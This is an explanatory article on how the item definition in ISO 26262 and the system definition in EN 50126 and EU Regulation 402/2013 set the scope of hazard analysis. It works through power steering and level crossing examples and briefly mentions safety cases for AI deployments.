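# How item definition in ISO 26262 and system definition in EN 50126 set the scope of hazard analysis

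## Why safety standards start with a written description of the system

In the car and railway industries, engineers describe a system in writing before they analyze how it could hurt someone. The description covers the system's purpose, functions and boundaries, what it connects to, and the conditions in which it should work. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls this description the item definition. An item is a system, or combination of systems, that carries out all or part of a function at the level of the whole vehicle. The counterpart in EN 50126, a European railway standard, is the system definition. Both standards base the hazard analysis on this description, so the people who write it largely decide which hazards the analysis will look for.

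### Functional safety, harm, hazard and risk

Both standards deal with functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" of injury or ill health, including harm caused indirectly by damage to property or the environment. Functional safety is the part of this that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a thermal sensor that cuts power to an electric motor before its windings overheat provides functional safety. Thicker insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not have to respond to an input. IEC adds that nobody can determine either kind of safety without considering the whole system and its environment.

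ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, wording that *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary, reproduces. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm, but ISO 26262 limits the term to sources that come from malfunctioning behaviour of the item.

Electric power steering shows how the terms fit together. When the driver turns the wheel, a sensor measures the torque, a control module works out how much help to give, and a motor adds its own torque to the driver's. The steering column still joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, so the driver can steer, with more effort, if the motor stops. Becker, Nasser and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System*, took a system of this kind through the first steps of ISO 26262 for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. They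 arrived at four hazards:

- The car moves sideways further or faster than the driver or another vehicle system commanded, or in the wrong direction.
- It moves sideways too little or too slowly.
- The motor's help disappears suddenly, with no warning to the driver.
- Badly positioned rear wheels drag and dull the car's response (the system they studied could steer all four wheels).

The harm would be the injuries in a crash resulting from one of these. The risk depends on how likely and how severe those injuries would be.

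### The safety life cycle and the safety case

The safety life cycle is the ordered set of activities that runs from a product's first concept through hazard analysis, requirements, design, operation, maintenance and modification to scrapping. The car and railway standards both descend from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems. IEC meant it to apply in any industry and to serve as a base from which particular industries could draft standards in their own vocabulary. The examples in its guide include emergency shutdown in chemical plants, crane load indicators, radiotherapy machines and railway signalling. The 2010 edition is still current, but IEC closed voting on a new edition of Part 1 on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the third edition of the standard in early 2027.

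Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, describes the early phases of this life cycle. In phase 1, engineers gather what they need to know about the "equipment under control" and its surroundings. This equipment is whatever is inherently dangerous, and Fowler reads the term broadly enough to include the movement of trains along a track. In phase 2 they set the scope of the analysis, and in phase 3 they look for hazards within it. Safety requirements come after that, and design comes later.

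Writing the description first helps analysts find hazards, as another of IEC's examples shows. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which the operator lifts to clean the blade. Analysis of the cleaning task produces a specific requirement that once the cover has risen 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. That requirement exists because somebody included cleaning in the description of the machine's use. An analyst with a description only of normal running, with the cover shut, would have had no reason to consider a hand near the blade.

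The description does not have to be right the first time. Fowler points out that IEC 61508 allows several rounds between scope definition and hazard analysis, and a hazard found late may well show that the boundary was in the wrong place.

A developer eventually has to persuade someone else that the system is safe. In many industries, developers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, quotes this definition. It dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and stresses that engineers should begin the case when development begins and maintain it until decommissioning. The written definition of the system specifies the application and environment,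 without which there is no claim for the evidence to support. More generally, the paper states that safety management "always begins with scoping the system and its context".

### ISO 26262 and EN 50126

Carmakers and their suppliers use ISO 26262 for electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, including trucks, buses and motorcycles but not mopeds. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), replaced one from 2011. ISO describes the series as an adaptation of IEC 61508. It includes requirements for relations between customers and suppliers, which matter because one company may build the steering and another the car. The standard covers fire, electric shock, toxic substances and similar dangers only if a malfunction of the electronics directly causes them. It does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when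 nothing has gone wrong. A third edition is on the way. The *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards institute, lists a working draft of Part 3, begun in October 2024, under a new title, "Product development at the item level".

Railway suppliers and railway duty holders (the standard's term for the organisations responsible for a railway's operation) use EN 50126 for signalling, trains and fixed installations. The current text of Part 1, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), replaced a 1999 edition. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards committee, requires its national members (34 at the time) to adopt it as a national standard. The standard covers reliability, availability and maintainability as well as safety. It applies at any level, from a complete railway down to a single component, so it uses the term "system under consideration" for whichever part the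 user is dealing with. Part 2, *EN 50126-2:2017*, gives guidance on defining that system and its interfaces "in order to conduct the risk analysis".

EN 50126 is linked to IEC 61508 a little more loosely than ISO 26262 is. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the international version derived from the 2017 European text, belongs to a series that IEC describes as part of the railway application of IEC 61508. For communication, signalling and processing systems, a supplier who has shown compliance with that series and two companion standards needs no further evaluation against IEC 61508. The standards resemble each other most clearly in the order of their early steps.

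| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262, Part 3 | EN 50126, Part 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Phase 1: concept | (no separate clause) | Phase 1: concept |
| Describing the system | Phase 2: overall scope definition | Clause 5: item definition | Phase 2: system definition and operational context |
| Looking for hazards | Phase 3: hazard and risk analysis | Clause 6: hazard analysis and risk assessment | Phase 3: risk analysis and evaluation |
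| Stating what safety requires | Phase 4: overall safety requirements | Clause 7: functional safety concept | Phase 4: specification of system requirements |

### How the description limits the search for hazards

Analysts look for hazards in the system as described, so they may never examine a function, interface or operating condition that is missing from the description.

Fowler gives the imaginary example of a town that wants to protect people who cross a busy road. The first decision is what to treat as the dangerous equipment. Fowler chooses the flow of traffic and treats pedestrians as part of its environment, because the traffic endangers them. He suggests that the analysis might cover only a designated crossing area and leave out hazards that traffic does not cause, collisions between vehicles, and vehicles that stray into pedestrian-only areas. These limits are reasonable, but they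 would exclude a collision that the new crossing helped to cause, such as when a driver brakes for someone on the crossing and a van behind fails to stop in time.

The power steering study works the same way. Becker and colleagues included rear-wheel steering in their description, and the fourth of their hazards came from it. If they had left the feature out, the analysis would not have included that hazard, even if the actual car could turn its rear wheels. The description also covers interfaces, including the steering requests that other systems in the car can send, such as one that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. But it assumes that those systems work correctly, so a faulty request falls outside the analysis. The study also assumes that the driver is fit to drive, which excludes drunk or distracted drivers.

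Sometimes a standard's scope excludes a hazard before engineers decide what to analyse. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems* (Becker, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) compares electric power steering with steer-by-wire, in which the driver's commands normally travel to the wheels only as electronic signals. The paper lists a complete failure to respond to the steering wheel among the hazards of steer-by-wire. For power steering, it leaves out the loss of mechanical steering, which could be just as dangerous for the driver, because ISO 26262 covers only electrical and electronic systems.

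Still, analysts can find some hazards that the description would not lead them to, because they bring their own knowledge. In a footnote, Becker and colleagues say that the malfunctions an analyst identifies depend on the item definition, but also on judgement and on how the analyst interprets the method's prompts. They started one of their two methods from a preliminary list of hazards that they had compiled from experience and published work.

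Whether an omission is documented also matters. Becker and colleagues noted alongside their assumptions what would follow if one did not hold. For example, faults in the tyres would need additional analysis, and failures on the driver's side would need a separate human factors study. A later engineer can act on a recorded exclusion like these, but has no such prompt to examine a function that nobody thought to write down.

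The same question now arises for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and were not built for one stated use. It also arises for their deployments, the particular arrangements in which people use them, each with its own instructions, tools, permissions, users and oversight. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety frameworks, and a safety case needs a given application and environment. Becker and colleagues could list 27 functions for a steering system, but it is much less clear what the list would contain for a model that drafts contracts in one office and runs commands on a company's servers in another, or whether it should describe the model or the deployment.

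## The item definition in ISO 26262

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, as quoted in *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (2021), defines an item as a "system or combination of systems, to which ISO 26262 is applied", that carries out "a function or part of a function at the vehicle level". Electric power steering qualifies because the driver can tell whether it works. A torque sensor on its own does not, because it affects the car only when a controller and a motor act on its reading.

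The phrase "to which ISO 26262 is applied" means that a system becomes an item when someone decides to apply the standard to it. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) proposes deleting those words, as ISO 4804, an ISO technical report on automated driving, also suggests. Without them, power steering would be an item even if nobody had applied the standard to it.

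### Item, function, system and element

An item is the equipment that provides a vehicle function. In power steering, the function is the lighter steering wheel that the driver feels. An item contains at least one system, which, according to Schildbach (2018) in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, must include at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator (a device that moves something). In power steering, these are the torque sensor, the control module and the motor. Systems consist of components, such as a microcontroller, and components consist of hardware parts and software units. "Element" means any system, component, hardware part or software unit, so the motor and a single program in the control module are both elements of the steering item.

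Whether something counts as an item or as a system within an item depends on who is developing it. Steimle and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car in front. A carmaker that treats the complete vehicle as its item can regard cruise control as one system within it, while the cruise control's supplier can treat the same equipment as an item. Steimle and colleagues see no contradiction in this, provided that each developer takes account of it when breaking an item down.

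Published accounts disagree about whether the item is the equipment. Schildbach calls the item the function, and uses "system" for the hardware and software that implement it. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) allows an item to be a "system, array or function". Both papers use the 2011 edition, and their reading has some merit, because engineers write the item definition before they have settled the details of the hardware, and much of it describes behaviour that a driver could observe. But the standard says that the item carries out the function, which suggests that the two are different. It also requires engineers to name the item's elements, and a function does not contain elements such as motors or sensors.

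The difference matters when the equipment changes but the function does not. Suppose a carmaker fits a faster steering motor without changing the steering assistance the driver gets. On Schildbach's reading the item is the same, but under the standard's wording it has changed, so someone has to check whether a fault could now turn the wheels further before the driver reacts.

### What clause 5 requires

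Clause 5 of Part 3 sets out the requirements for an item definition in about a page. In ISO's 28-page *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), it begins on page 4, and the clause on hazard analysis runs from page 5 to page 12. Lindland (2023), in *ISO 26262 Road Vehicle Functional Safety (Part 3)*, discusses the requirements by number. Requirement 5.4.1 concerns the item itself, and 5.4.2 concerns its boundary, its interfaces and engineers' assumptions about everything outside the boundary.

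Under 5.4.1, engineers begin with the law and any relevant standards. For a car sold in Europe, the steering team would list UN Regulation No. 79, which includes a limit on how hard a driver may have to pull on the wheel after the assistance fails. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) observes that ISO 26262 concentrates on requirements of this kind and does not give stakeholders' other needs a central role. A complaint that the steering feels vague would probably enter the item definition only if an engineer restated it as a description of how the car should behave.

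The next entry in the item definition covers the item's behaviour and operating modes. A definition for power steering might state that the motor helps most at parking speeds and less on a motorway, gives no help when the car is switched off, and reduces its help if it overheats. It might also include emergency operation, which ISO's vocabulary defines as an operating mode that keeps an item safe after a fault until it reaches a safe state.

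These statements also affect what counts as a malfunction. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning behaviour, which Schildbach quotes as any "failure or unintended behavior" with respect to the design intent, and the item definition is an early written record of that intent. For example, if the definition includes reduced steering assistance when the motor overheats, steering that turns heavy halfway through a long parking manoeuvre is intended behaviour. Any resulting injury would then fall under the safety of the intended functionality, which a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers. If the definition leaves the reduction out, the same heavy steering looks like a malfunction.

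Engineers also record the item's dependencies and its operating environment. Power steering needs current from the car's electrical supply and usually a road-speed signal from another control unit. It also has to withstand heat, cold, vibration and water. Another entry under 5.4.1 covers known failures and hazards. If the steering on an earlier model pulled to one side after water got into a connector, the team would note it here so that analysts who never worked on that model know about it. The last entry covers what the actuators can do, or what engineers assume they can do, such as how much torque the power steering motor can apply and how quickly.

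For 5.4.2, the fullest free account is *ISO 26262 Part 3.5* (2018), an engineer's blog post from six months before the current edition appeared, so its wording may differ slightly from the published text. It explains that an electronic unit seldom works alone. The driver affects it, and so do the mechanical parts that it controls or monitors and the environment in which it operates. The blog's list of what engineers must consider when drawing the boundary looks like this for power steering:

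| What engineers consider | An entry for power steering |
|---|---|
| The elements of the item | Torque sensor, control module with its software, motor |
| Assumed effects of the item's behaviour on the vehicle | Motor torque turns the front wheels, and the driver feels it through the steering wheel |
| What other items require from this one | Lane centring needs the motor to carry out its steering requests |
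| What this item requires from others | Electrical power; a road-speed signal |
| How the systems involved share out the functions | The steering module, not the lane-centring module, limits the size of a request |

The last row is easy to neglect because each system can look complete without it. Something has to limit how sharply a computer may steer a car at speed, and either module could do it. Unless the definition assigns the limit to one of them, both teams may build one, with different values, or both may leave it out.

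A failure in one item can cause failures in another. The 2011 edition defined a cascading failure as one in which the failure of an element causes other elements of the same item to fail. The 2018 vocabulary extends the term to elements of a different item. A short circuit in the steering motor that pulled down the supply voltage and reset the brake controller would count, even if steering and brakes were separate items with separate teams. To find this failure, analysts need the item definition to list the shared power supply as an interface.

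Writing in the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Lindland expects engineers to keep updating the item definition during hazard analysis, design and testing. They should describe new functions as they appear, along with their dependencies and interactions with other items. This is sensible advice, but it means that analysts who rated the hazards of an early version have to notice when a later one invalidates their work.

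### Lane centring, truck bodies and driverless cars

A lane-centring system uses a camera to find the lane markings, calculates a steering correction, and sends it to the power steering. The system has a sensor and a controller, but the motor that makes the correction is part of the power steering. The system is therefore not an item by Schildbach's test, which requires an actuator.

The carmaker could draw a larger boundary that includes the camera, the lane-centring controller and the steering. The definition allows this because an item can be a combination of systems. The analysts could then follow an error from the camera to the road. But the steering also serves the driver directly, and perhaps a parking system too, so the same steering motor would belong to several items. The motor's supplier may also have finished the safety work years earlier for a different customer.

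Alternatively, lane centring and steering can be two items, with the steering request as the interface between them. "Part of a function" in the 2018 definition fits this arrangement well, because neither item keeps the car in its lane alone. The arrangement works only if the two item definitions agree. The steering definition should list whatever lane centring requires from the steering as a requirement of another item, with the same limits and response time.

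The item definitions of two interacting systems can easily be inconsistent. Becker and colleagues, for instance, assumed that requests from other vehicle systems would be correct. If a lane-centring team assumed that the steering would refuse any dangerous request, both assumptions would be reasonable, but nobody would have analysed a dangerous request that the steering obeys. ISO 26262 provides for a development interface agreement, in which a customer and a supplier record who will do which safety activities and which documents they will exchange. But two suppliers to the same carmaker are not each other's customers, so the carmaker would have to compare their item definitions.

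With trucks, the steering team may not know what the finished vehicle will be. A truck maker can sell a chassis with a cab and engine to another company, a body builder, which adds a cement mixer or refuse-collection equipment. The 2018 edition, the first to cover trucks, calls the truck maker's product the base vehicle, and Part 3 has a subclause on managing the resulting variation during hazard analysis. To define power steering for the base vehicle, an engineer has to make assumptions about the weight and height of a body that someone else will choose. If the body falls outside those assumptions, the steering team's analysis does not cover the finished vehicle.

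At the other extreme, one item can be an entire automated vehicle. Steimle and colleagues accept a complete vehicle as an item, *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* refers to a "vehicle-level Item", and Schildbach argues that the safety concept has to cover the whole automated vehicle, of which the controller is only one part. The definition does not forbid this, but its entries become hard to fill in. For power steering, "behaviour at vehicle level" means how much the motor helps and when. For a driverless car, it means everything the car does in traffic, in any weather, among animals and other drivers, possibly with some of its own equipment broken. Schildbach expects the number of requirements to explode and thinks it "may even become infinite".

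Operating modes are also harder to define for automated driving. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that a function can switch itself off when it detects a fault and leave the vehicle in a safe state. A driver can still steer when the power steering switches off, although the wheel is heavy. But if automated driving switches off at speed and nobody is ready to take over, no one is steering. The item definition therefore has to include modes in which the vehicle keeps driving despite a fault.

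Schildbach suggests handling some of the difficulty with the item definition by restricting the vehicle to specific, well-defined environments. Engineers now call such a set of conditions an operational design domain. A team could plausibly write down the behaviour of a shuttle that runs at low speed on one fenced route. Splitting the vehicle into smaller items would also shorten each list, but it would create more interfaces like the one for lane centring, and somebody would still need to describe how the whole car should drive. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) acknowledges the debate over whether ISO 26262 suits automated vehicles, but says it was the closest fit for analysing their functional safety until a complementary standard on intended functionality became available.

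### Changing an existing item

Carmakers often revise an existing steering system instead of designing a new one. In that case, ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis. Engineers first establish whether the item is new, modified, or unchanged but going into a different environment. For an existing item, they then compare the design, implementation and conditions of use before and after the change. They use the differences to determine which documents are no longer valid and which safety activities they must repeat.

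The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 Part 3 covered impact analysis in a separate step called "initiation of the safety lifecycle". The 2018 edition removed that step and moved the impact analysis to Part 2, on safety management. Under the 2011 wording, a company that altered a system predating the standard had to develop only the modifications according to ISO 26262. Under the 2018 wording, the company tailors the lifecycle to the alteration. This better suits a small change with wide effects, because the work required depends on what the change affects rather than on how much of the design is new.

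Adding lane centring to a car with established power steering changes the item definition, even if few parts change. The motor and torque sensor may be identical, and the steering software may need only a new input. But the old definition described a motor that responded to the driver's hands, and now a computer can command it while the driver looks away from the road. Comparing the two item definitions would show a new interface, a new operating mode and a different role for the driver, while an impact analysis that compared only the parts would find almost nothing.

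Sometimes a company can use an item's record in service in place of the full development process. Schildbach gives the limits for this "proven in use" argument. For ASIL D, the strictest safety grade, the observed incident rate must be below one per billion hours of operation, and for ASIL A, the least strict, it must be below a thousand per billion hours. The argument depends on the definition as much as on the record, because in ISO's vocabulary a candidate must have a definition and conditions of use that are identical or very nearly identical to those of something already released and in operation. A billion hours without an incident in small hatchbacks would therefore be weak evidence for using the item in a heavy van.

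### Elements developed before the item exists

A company that makes microcontrollers has to design a chip before it has an item definition. It designs the same chip for many customers, who may use it in different systems, such as steering or braking. ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes this as a safety-related element "not developed in the context of a specific item".

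The chip's maker has no actual item to design for, so it assumes one, including its safety requirements, their ASIL and its connections, and designs the chip to suit. The 2018 edition's vocabulary uses "ASIL capability" to mean that an element can meet *assumed* safety requirements at a given ASIL. A chip with ASIL D capability is therefore suitable for an ASIL D function only if the customer's requirements match the ones its maker assumed.

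In its documentation, Microchip calls the conditions attached to the chip "assumptions of use". One might be that a separate circuit monitors the supply voltage. The steering team has to compare each assumption with its own item definition. If the car has no such circuit, the team can add one, ask for a change to the chip, or show that the steering is safe without it. The team cannot reasonably cite the chip's safety documentation as though the circuit were there.

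Schildbach gives an example with numbers, for a control unit and not just a chip. Engineers measure hardware failures in "fit", where one fit is one fault per billion hours. Under ISO 26262, the permissible rate of random hardware failures that violate a given ASIL D safety goal is 10 fit. A control unit developed out of context might come with a safety manual that gives its contribution as 3 fit, which leaves

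10 − 3 = 7 fit

for the torque sensor, the motor and the rest of the hardware. The maker cannot know which faults would matter in a steering system, so the figure of 3 includes all kinds of faults in the unit, some of which would not violate a safety goal. The customer gets a cautious number and is spared an analysis of the unit's circuits. In exchange it has to trust a calculation that somebody made without knowing what the unit was for.

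Software written without ISO 26262 in mind has no such manual. Schildbach noted that developers of automated vehicles often rely on open-source tools and libraries of this sort. ISO/PAS 8926, a specification published in 2024, covers the use of pre-existing software elements. BSI's page for the British committee responsible for this area, *AUE/32/1*, lists it beside the revision of ISO 26262.

### The third edition

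The third edition of ISO 26262 is now at the public draft stage. A 12-week ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as change management, opened on 14 October 2026 and should run until early January 2027. The ballot on Part 10, the guidelines, opened the same day, and BSI opened Parts 7, 8 and 9 for public comment in Britain. Part 1, the vocabulary on which the definition of "item" depends, was at an earlier stage in the spring, with comments on its second working draft closing on 3 March 2026. The certification company UL said in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) not to expect publication before 2027, which still looks right.

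These public records contain only titles and scopes, and none gives new wording for clause 5. The scope of the Part 8 draft still limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance. The only visible change close to the item definition is in the project that DIN lists, where the title of Part 3 is "Product development at the item level" instead of "Concept phase". Parts 4, 5 and 6 already have matching titles for the system, hardware and software levels. The new title would make the item the top level of product development, which suggests that teams should keep working on its definition after the concept is finished, much as Lindland advises. However, the requirements under the new title could turn out to be nearly the same.

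## The system definition in EN 50126 and European railway law

In EN 50126, the system under consideration can be anything from an entire railway to one sensor beside the track, whereas ISO 26262 defines items by what they do for the whole vehicle. EN 50126 makes the system definition one step in a life cycle of 12 phases. European railways must also follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), on assessing the risks of changes to a railway. The regulation lists seven things that the system definition must address and makes one organisation responsible for the whole risk assessment. Michiels and Spanhoff (2025), in *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, a report for the EU's railway agency, describe the regulation's process as aligned with EN 50126, so one definition can reasonably serve for both.

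### Phases 1 to 3, and systems within systems

In a hypothetical example, a signaller in a control centre operates a level crossing on a two-track line beside a school. When a train approaches, the signaller lowers the barriers, checks a camera picture to make sure that nobody is between them, and then clears the signal for the train. The company that runs the track wants to automate this work, using track sensors to start the sequence and a radar to check that the crossing is empty.

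In phase 1 of EN 50126, the concept phase, the project team would gather information about the proposal, such as the reasons for it, the equipment and rules already in use at the crossing, past accidents and the relevant law. In phase 2, system definition and operational context, the team would write down what the new control does, where it ends and how the railway will use it, including how many trains pass and who maintains the equipment. In phase 3, risk analysis and evaluation, analysts would look for hazards in the system as described, estimate the risks and judge whether they are acceptable. The team would specify requirements in phase 4 and would not start design until phase 6.

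Phase 2 takes up about four pages in IEC's 2025 version of the railway standard, while the item definition in ISO 26262 takes up about one. Page counts are a crude measure, but a railway definition does have more to cover because it includes how people will operate and maintain the system.

The crossing is a system, but it is also part of the line's signalling, which is part of the railway. To its manufacturer, the radar is a system too. EN 50126 can apply at each of these levels, and each has its own life cycle. In phase 5 the crossing team divides its requirements among the parts, and the manufacturer uses the radar's share in its own system definition. The barriers are elements of the crossing but part of the radar's environment. If metal barriers reflect the radar's signal and hide a child behind them, the manufacturer's analysts will probably find the problem only if someone has told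 them about the barriers. Part 2 of EN 50126 therefore gives guidance on a system's interactions with its own subsystems as well as with other systems.

EN 50126 does not apply to unmodified aspects of an existing system, but this exclusion can be hard to interpret. At the crossing, a "crossing clear" message goes to the interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from letting a train onto an unsafe route. The interlocking and the message would stay the same after the change, but the message would be based on a radar's output instead of a person's judgement, so the team should treat this interface as modified.

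### The 2024 amendment and the international version

CENELEC approved an amendment to Part 1 of EN 50126 in October 2024 and published it the following month. CENELEC members had until the end of November 2025 to adopt the amendment and have until the end of November 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

Most of the amendment revises definitions, and several of these affect what a system definition contains. A function is an action or activity with a defined output in response to a defined input. Engineers can specify it without deciding whether equipment, people or both will perform it. For example, "Confirm that the crossing is clear" is the same function whether a signaller or a radar performs it, so the team can compare the two directly.

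The amended text also defines a generic product, such as an axle counter, as one that is independent of any application but meets predefined boundary conditions, interfaces and functionality. This is close to the safety element out of context in ISO 26262. The amended text adds a definition of harm that includes damage to property or the environment, which the ISO 26262 definition leaves out. If a train hit an empty lorry on the crossing and nobody was hurt, the damage would still be harm under the railway definition.

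The international version, IEC 62278-1, appeared in July 2025. Together with Part 2, it replaces the 2002 edition. IEC added material on systems at several levels, organisational requirements and safety cases, as well as Annex D, which gives guidance on system definition.

Annex D is two pages of guidance, not requirements. Its method for working out a system's structure is to list the system's functions and break them into smaller ones. For the crossing, "protect road users from trains" might become detecting the train, warning people, closing the road and confirming that it is clear. A team that started from a list of equipment could easily miss a function that no equipment performs yet. The annex also covers parties, stakeholders and system boundaries under one heading, which makes sense for railways because the edge of a system is often where another company's responsibility begins.

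### The proposer and the seven required points

EN 50126 includes no approval process. The regulation supplies much of the legal framework. It makes the "proposer", the organisation making a change, responsible for the change's risk assessment. The proposer is usually an infrastructure manager, which runs the track and signals, or a railway undertaking, which runs trains. It can also be an organisation in charge of maintaining vehicles, a manufacturer or client seeking certification, or an applicant for permission to put part of a railway into service. Suppliers may do much of the analysis, but at the end the proposer must declare in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level.

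Britain kept the regulation, with corrections, after leaving the EU, and the British regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, explains it in *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024). If a manufacturer puts a new product on the market as proposer, that change is complete once the product is on sale. The company that installs the product then becomes the proposer of a new change, and concentrates on compatibility with the route and safe integration without repeating the manufacturer's assessment. So if the radar's manufacturer acted as a proposer, the radar would appear in two system definitions, written by different companies for different purposes.

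The table applies the regulation's seven points to the imaginary crossing, for which the infrastructure manager is the proposer.

| What the definition must address | An entry for the crossing |
|---|---|
| Objective, or intended purpose | Keep trains and road users apart without a signaller's attention at each closure |
| Functions and elements, including human, technical and operational ones | Detect trains, warn road users, close the road, confirm that it is clear, reopen it; sensors, radar, controller, lights, barriers; a signaller who takes over after a fault, and the rules for doing so |
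| Boundary, including other interacting systems | The equipment and its operation are inside; the interlocking and the traffic lights at a nearby road junction are outside |
| Physical and functional interfaces | Power cables and the road surface; "train approaching" comes in and "crossing clear" goes out |
| Environment | Snow, darkness, vibration, electrical interference from trains, crowds at the end of the school day |
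| Existing safety measures, and later the new safety requirements | The signaller's camera check, the warning lights, the speed limit for trains |
| Assumptions that determine the limits of the risk assessment | No train exceeds 120 km/h; queues from the road junction do not reach the crossing |

The objective can affect the hazards even though it takes up only one line. If the company also wanted to shorten the wait for drivers, the designers would have a reason to lower the barriers later, leaving a slow pedestrian less time to get clear. If the definition did not mention this aim, the analysts might not understand why the warning time kept shrinking.

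Road users are a less obvious entry under interfaces. The Office of Rail and Road asks proposers to include interfaces with people and with non-railway organisations, and gives road users at level crossings as an example. The European Commission defines interfaces as all points of interaction during a system's life, but mentions only cooperation between "different actors of the rail sector", which a reader could take to exclude motorists.

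The regulator also counts operating rules, procedures and staff competence as part of the environment, along with weather and electrical interference. This fits a little awkwardly with the regulation's second point, under which people can be elements of the system. One way to reconcile the two is to put the signaller's task inside the system and treat the training behind it as a condition that the company has to maintain. However, analysts often take the environment as given. If they do that with competence, they may not ask how a signaller will stay in practice when, after automation, he or she might deal with a failed crossing only once or twice a year.

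The team also needs to describe existing safety measures carefully, because the change may remove one. The old rules might require the signaller to confirm that the crossing is clear, and a radar can do that. But the signaller may also have noticed a lorry breaking down just short of the rails, or children daring each other to duck under the barriers. If the definition includes only the official task, the radar will look like a complete replacement for the signaller.

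The assumptions, listed last, limit where the results apply. If a proposer does not know where a system will operate, the British guidance is to assume the intended or most likely environment and record it as the initial limit of use. Whoever puts the system into use, possibly a different proposer, should then review the assumptions and analyse any differences.

An assumption can also fail later, without any change to the railway. If a supermarket opens near the crossing, queues from the road junction may start to reach the tracks. The regulation applies to changes to the railway system, so the supermarket's opening would not by itself start a new risk assessment. The British guidance expects companies to update the hazard record, which lists hazards and the measures against them, when an assumption about a system changes. But somebody at the infrastructure manager would first have to notice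 the traffic and connect it with an assumption made years earlier.

### Failures, emergencies and the test of completeness

Most entries in the table describe normal operation. The Office of Rail and Road also expects the definition to cover degraded and emergency modes. For the crossing, the team would have to describe what happens when the radar fails, when the power goes off with the barriers down, and when an ambulance is waiting to cross. If the radar fails, the signaller might go back to using the cameras. That works only if the project keeps them, and a team that had described only normal operation might remove them to save money.

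The definition should also describe the system before, during and after the change. The period during the change is easy to forget because it is meant to be short. But while contractors are fitting the new equipment at the crossing, the old control may be out of use and an attendant may be stopping the traffic.

The regulator suggests that the proposer check whether a definition is complete by trying to describe the system's elements, boundaries, interfaces and functions. The description should model the system's structure and how it behaves, both normally and when it fails. The proposer can add the existing safety measures afterwards.

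The test should reveal a vague definition. A team that cannot say which company owns the cable between the radar and the controller has not finished drawing the boundary. The test is less useful for finding a false definition, since the team might describe the crossing fluently and still be wrong about how schoolchildren use it. It also omits the environment and the assumptions, where such mistakes are likely. Visiting the crossing when school finishes would probably be a better way to find them.

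### The preliminary definition and significant changes

The regulation requires the full risk management process only for significant changes. The proposer first decides whether a change affects safety at all. If it does, and no national rule settles the matter, the proposer uses expert judgement and six criteria set by the European Commission:

- **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for protection outside it. At the crossing, a train could hit a school minibus.
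- **Novelty:** whether the change is new to the railway sector or new to the company making it. A radar that is common elsewhere could still be new to this company.
- **Complexity:** how complicated the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether the company would be unable to monitor the change throughout the system's life and intervene.
- **Reversibility:** whether the company would be unable to return to the old system, for instance because it had removed the cameras.
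- **Additionality:** whether the change is significant when the company considers it together with other recent safety-related changes to the same system that it did not judge significant.

The regulation gives no thresholds or weights. The Office of Rail and Road suggests starting with additionality, because it settles how large the change is. The proposer can then treat novelty and complexity as a measure of uncertainty and weigh that against the consequence of failure. Monitoring and reversibility help with cases that are still unclear. By this method the radar would almost certainly be significant, because people could die if it failed and a machine would replace a person's judgement. Replacing the warning lamps with similar ones probably would not be significant.

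Proposers need some description of the change before they can apply the criteria, which the British guidance calls the preliminary system definition. This description states what is changing and covers the first four of the seven points, from the objective to the interfaces, in as much detail as the decision requires. The proposer can add the environment, the existing safety measures and the assumptions later. This saves work on small changes, but the first criterion depends on protection outside the system, and a proposer who has not yet looked at existing safety measures may misjudge it. The British Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS, 2021) advises that a preliminary definition and a preliminary risk assessment should be enough for the decision, but that the proposer may have to revise it as the design develops.

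If the change is significant, the proposer must appoint an independent assessment body to examine how it applied the process and what the results were. This body can be in-house if it is sufficiently independent of the project. Among other things, it checks whether the proposer has adequately defined the part of the system that is changing. It cannot question the proposer's decision about whether the change is significant, but the regulator may check how the proposer reached that decision. If the change is not significant, the proposer must still manage the risks, but no assessment body has to examine them.

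The wording of the preliminary definition can therefore determine whether the full definition gets an independent check. For example, "replace a camera with a radar" sounds like routine renewal, but readers would expect an assessor if the same project were described as "transfer the final check for trapped people from a signaller to a machine".

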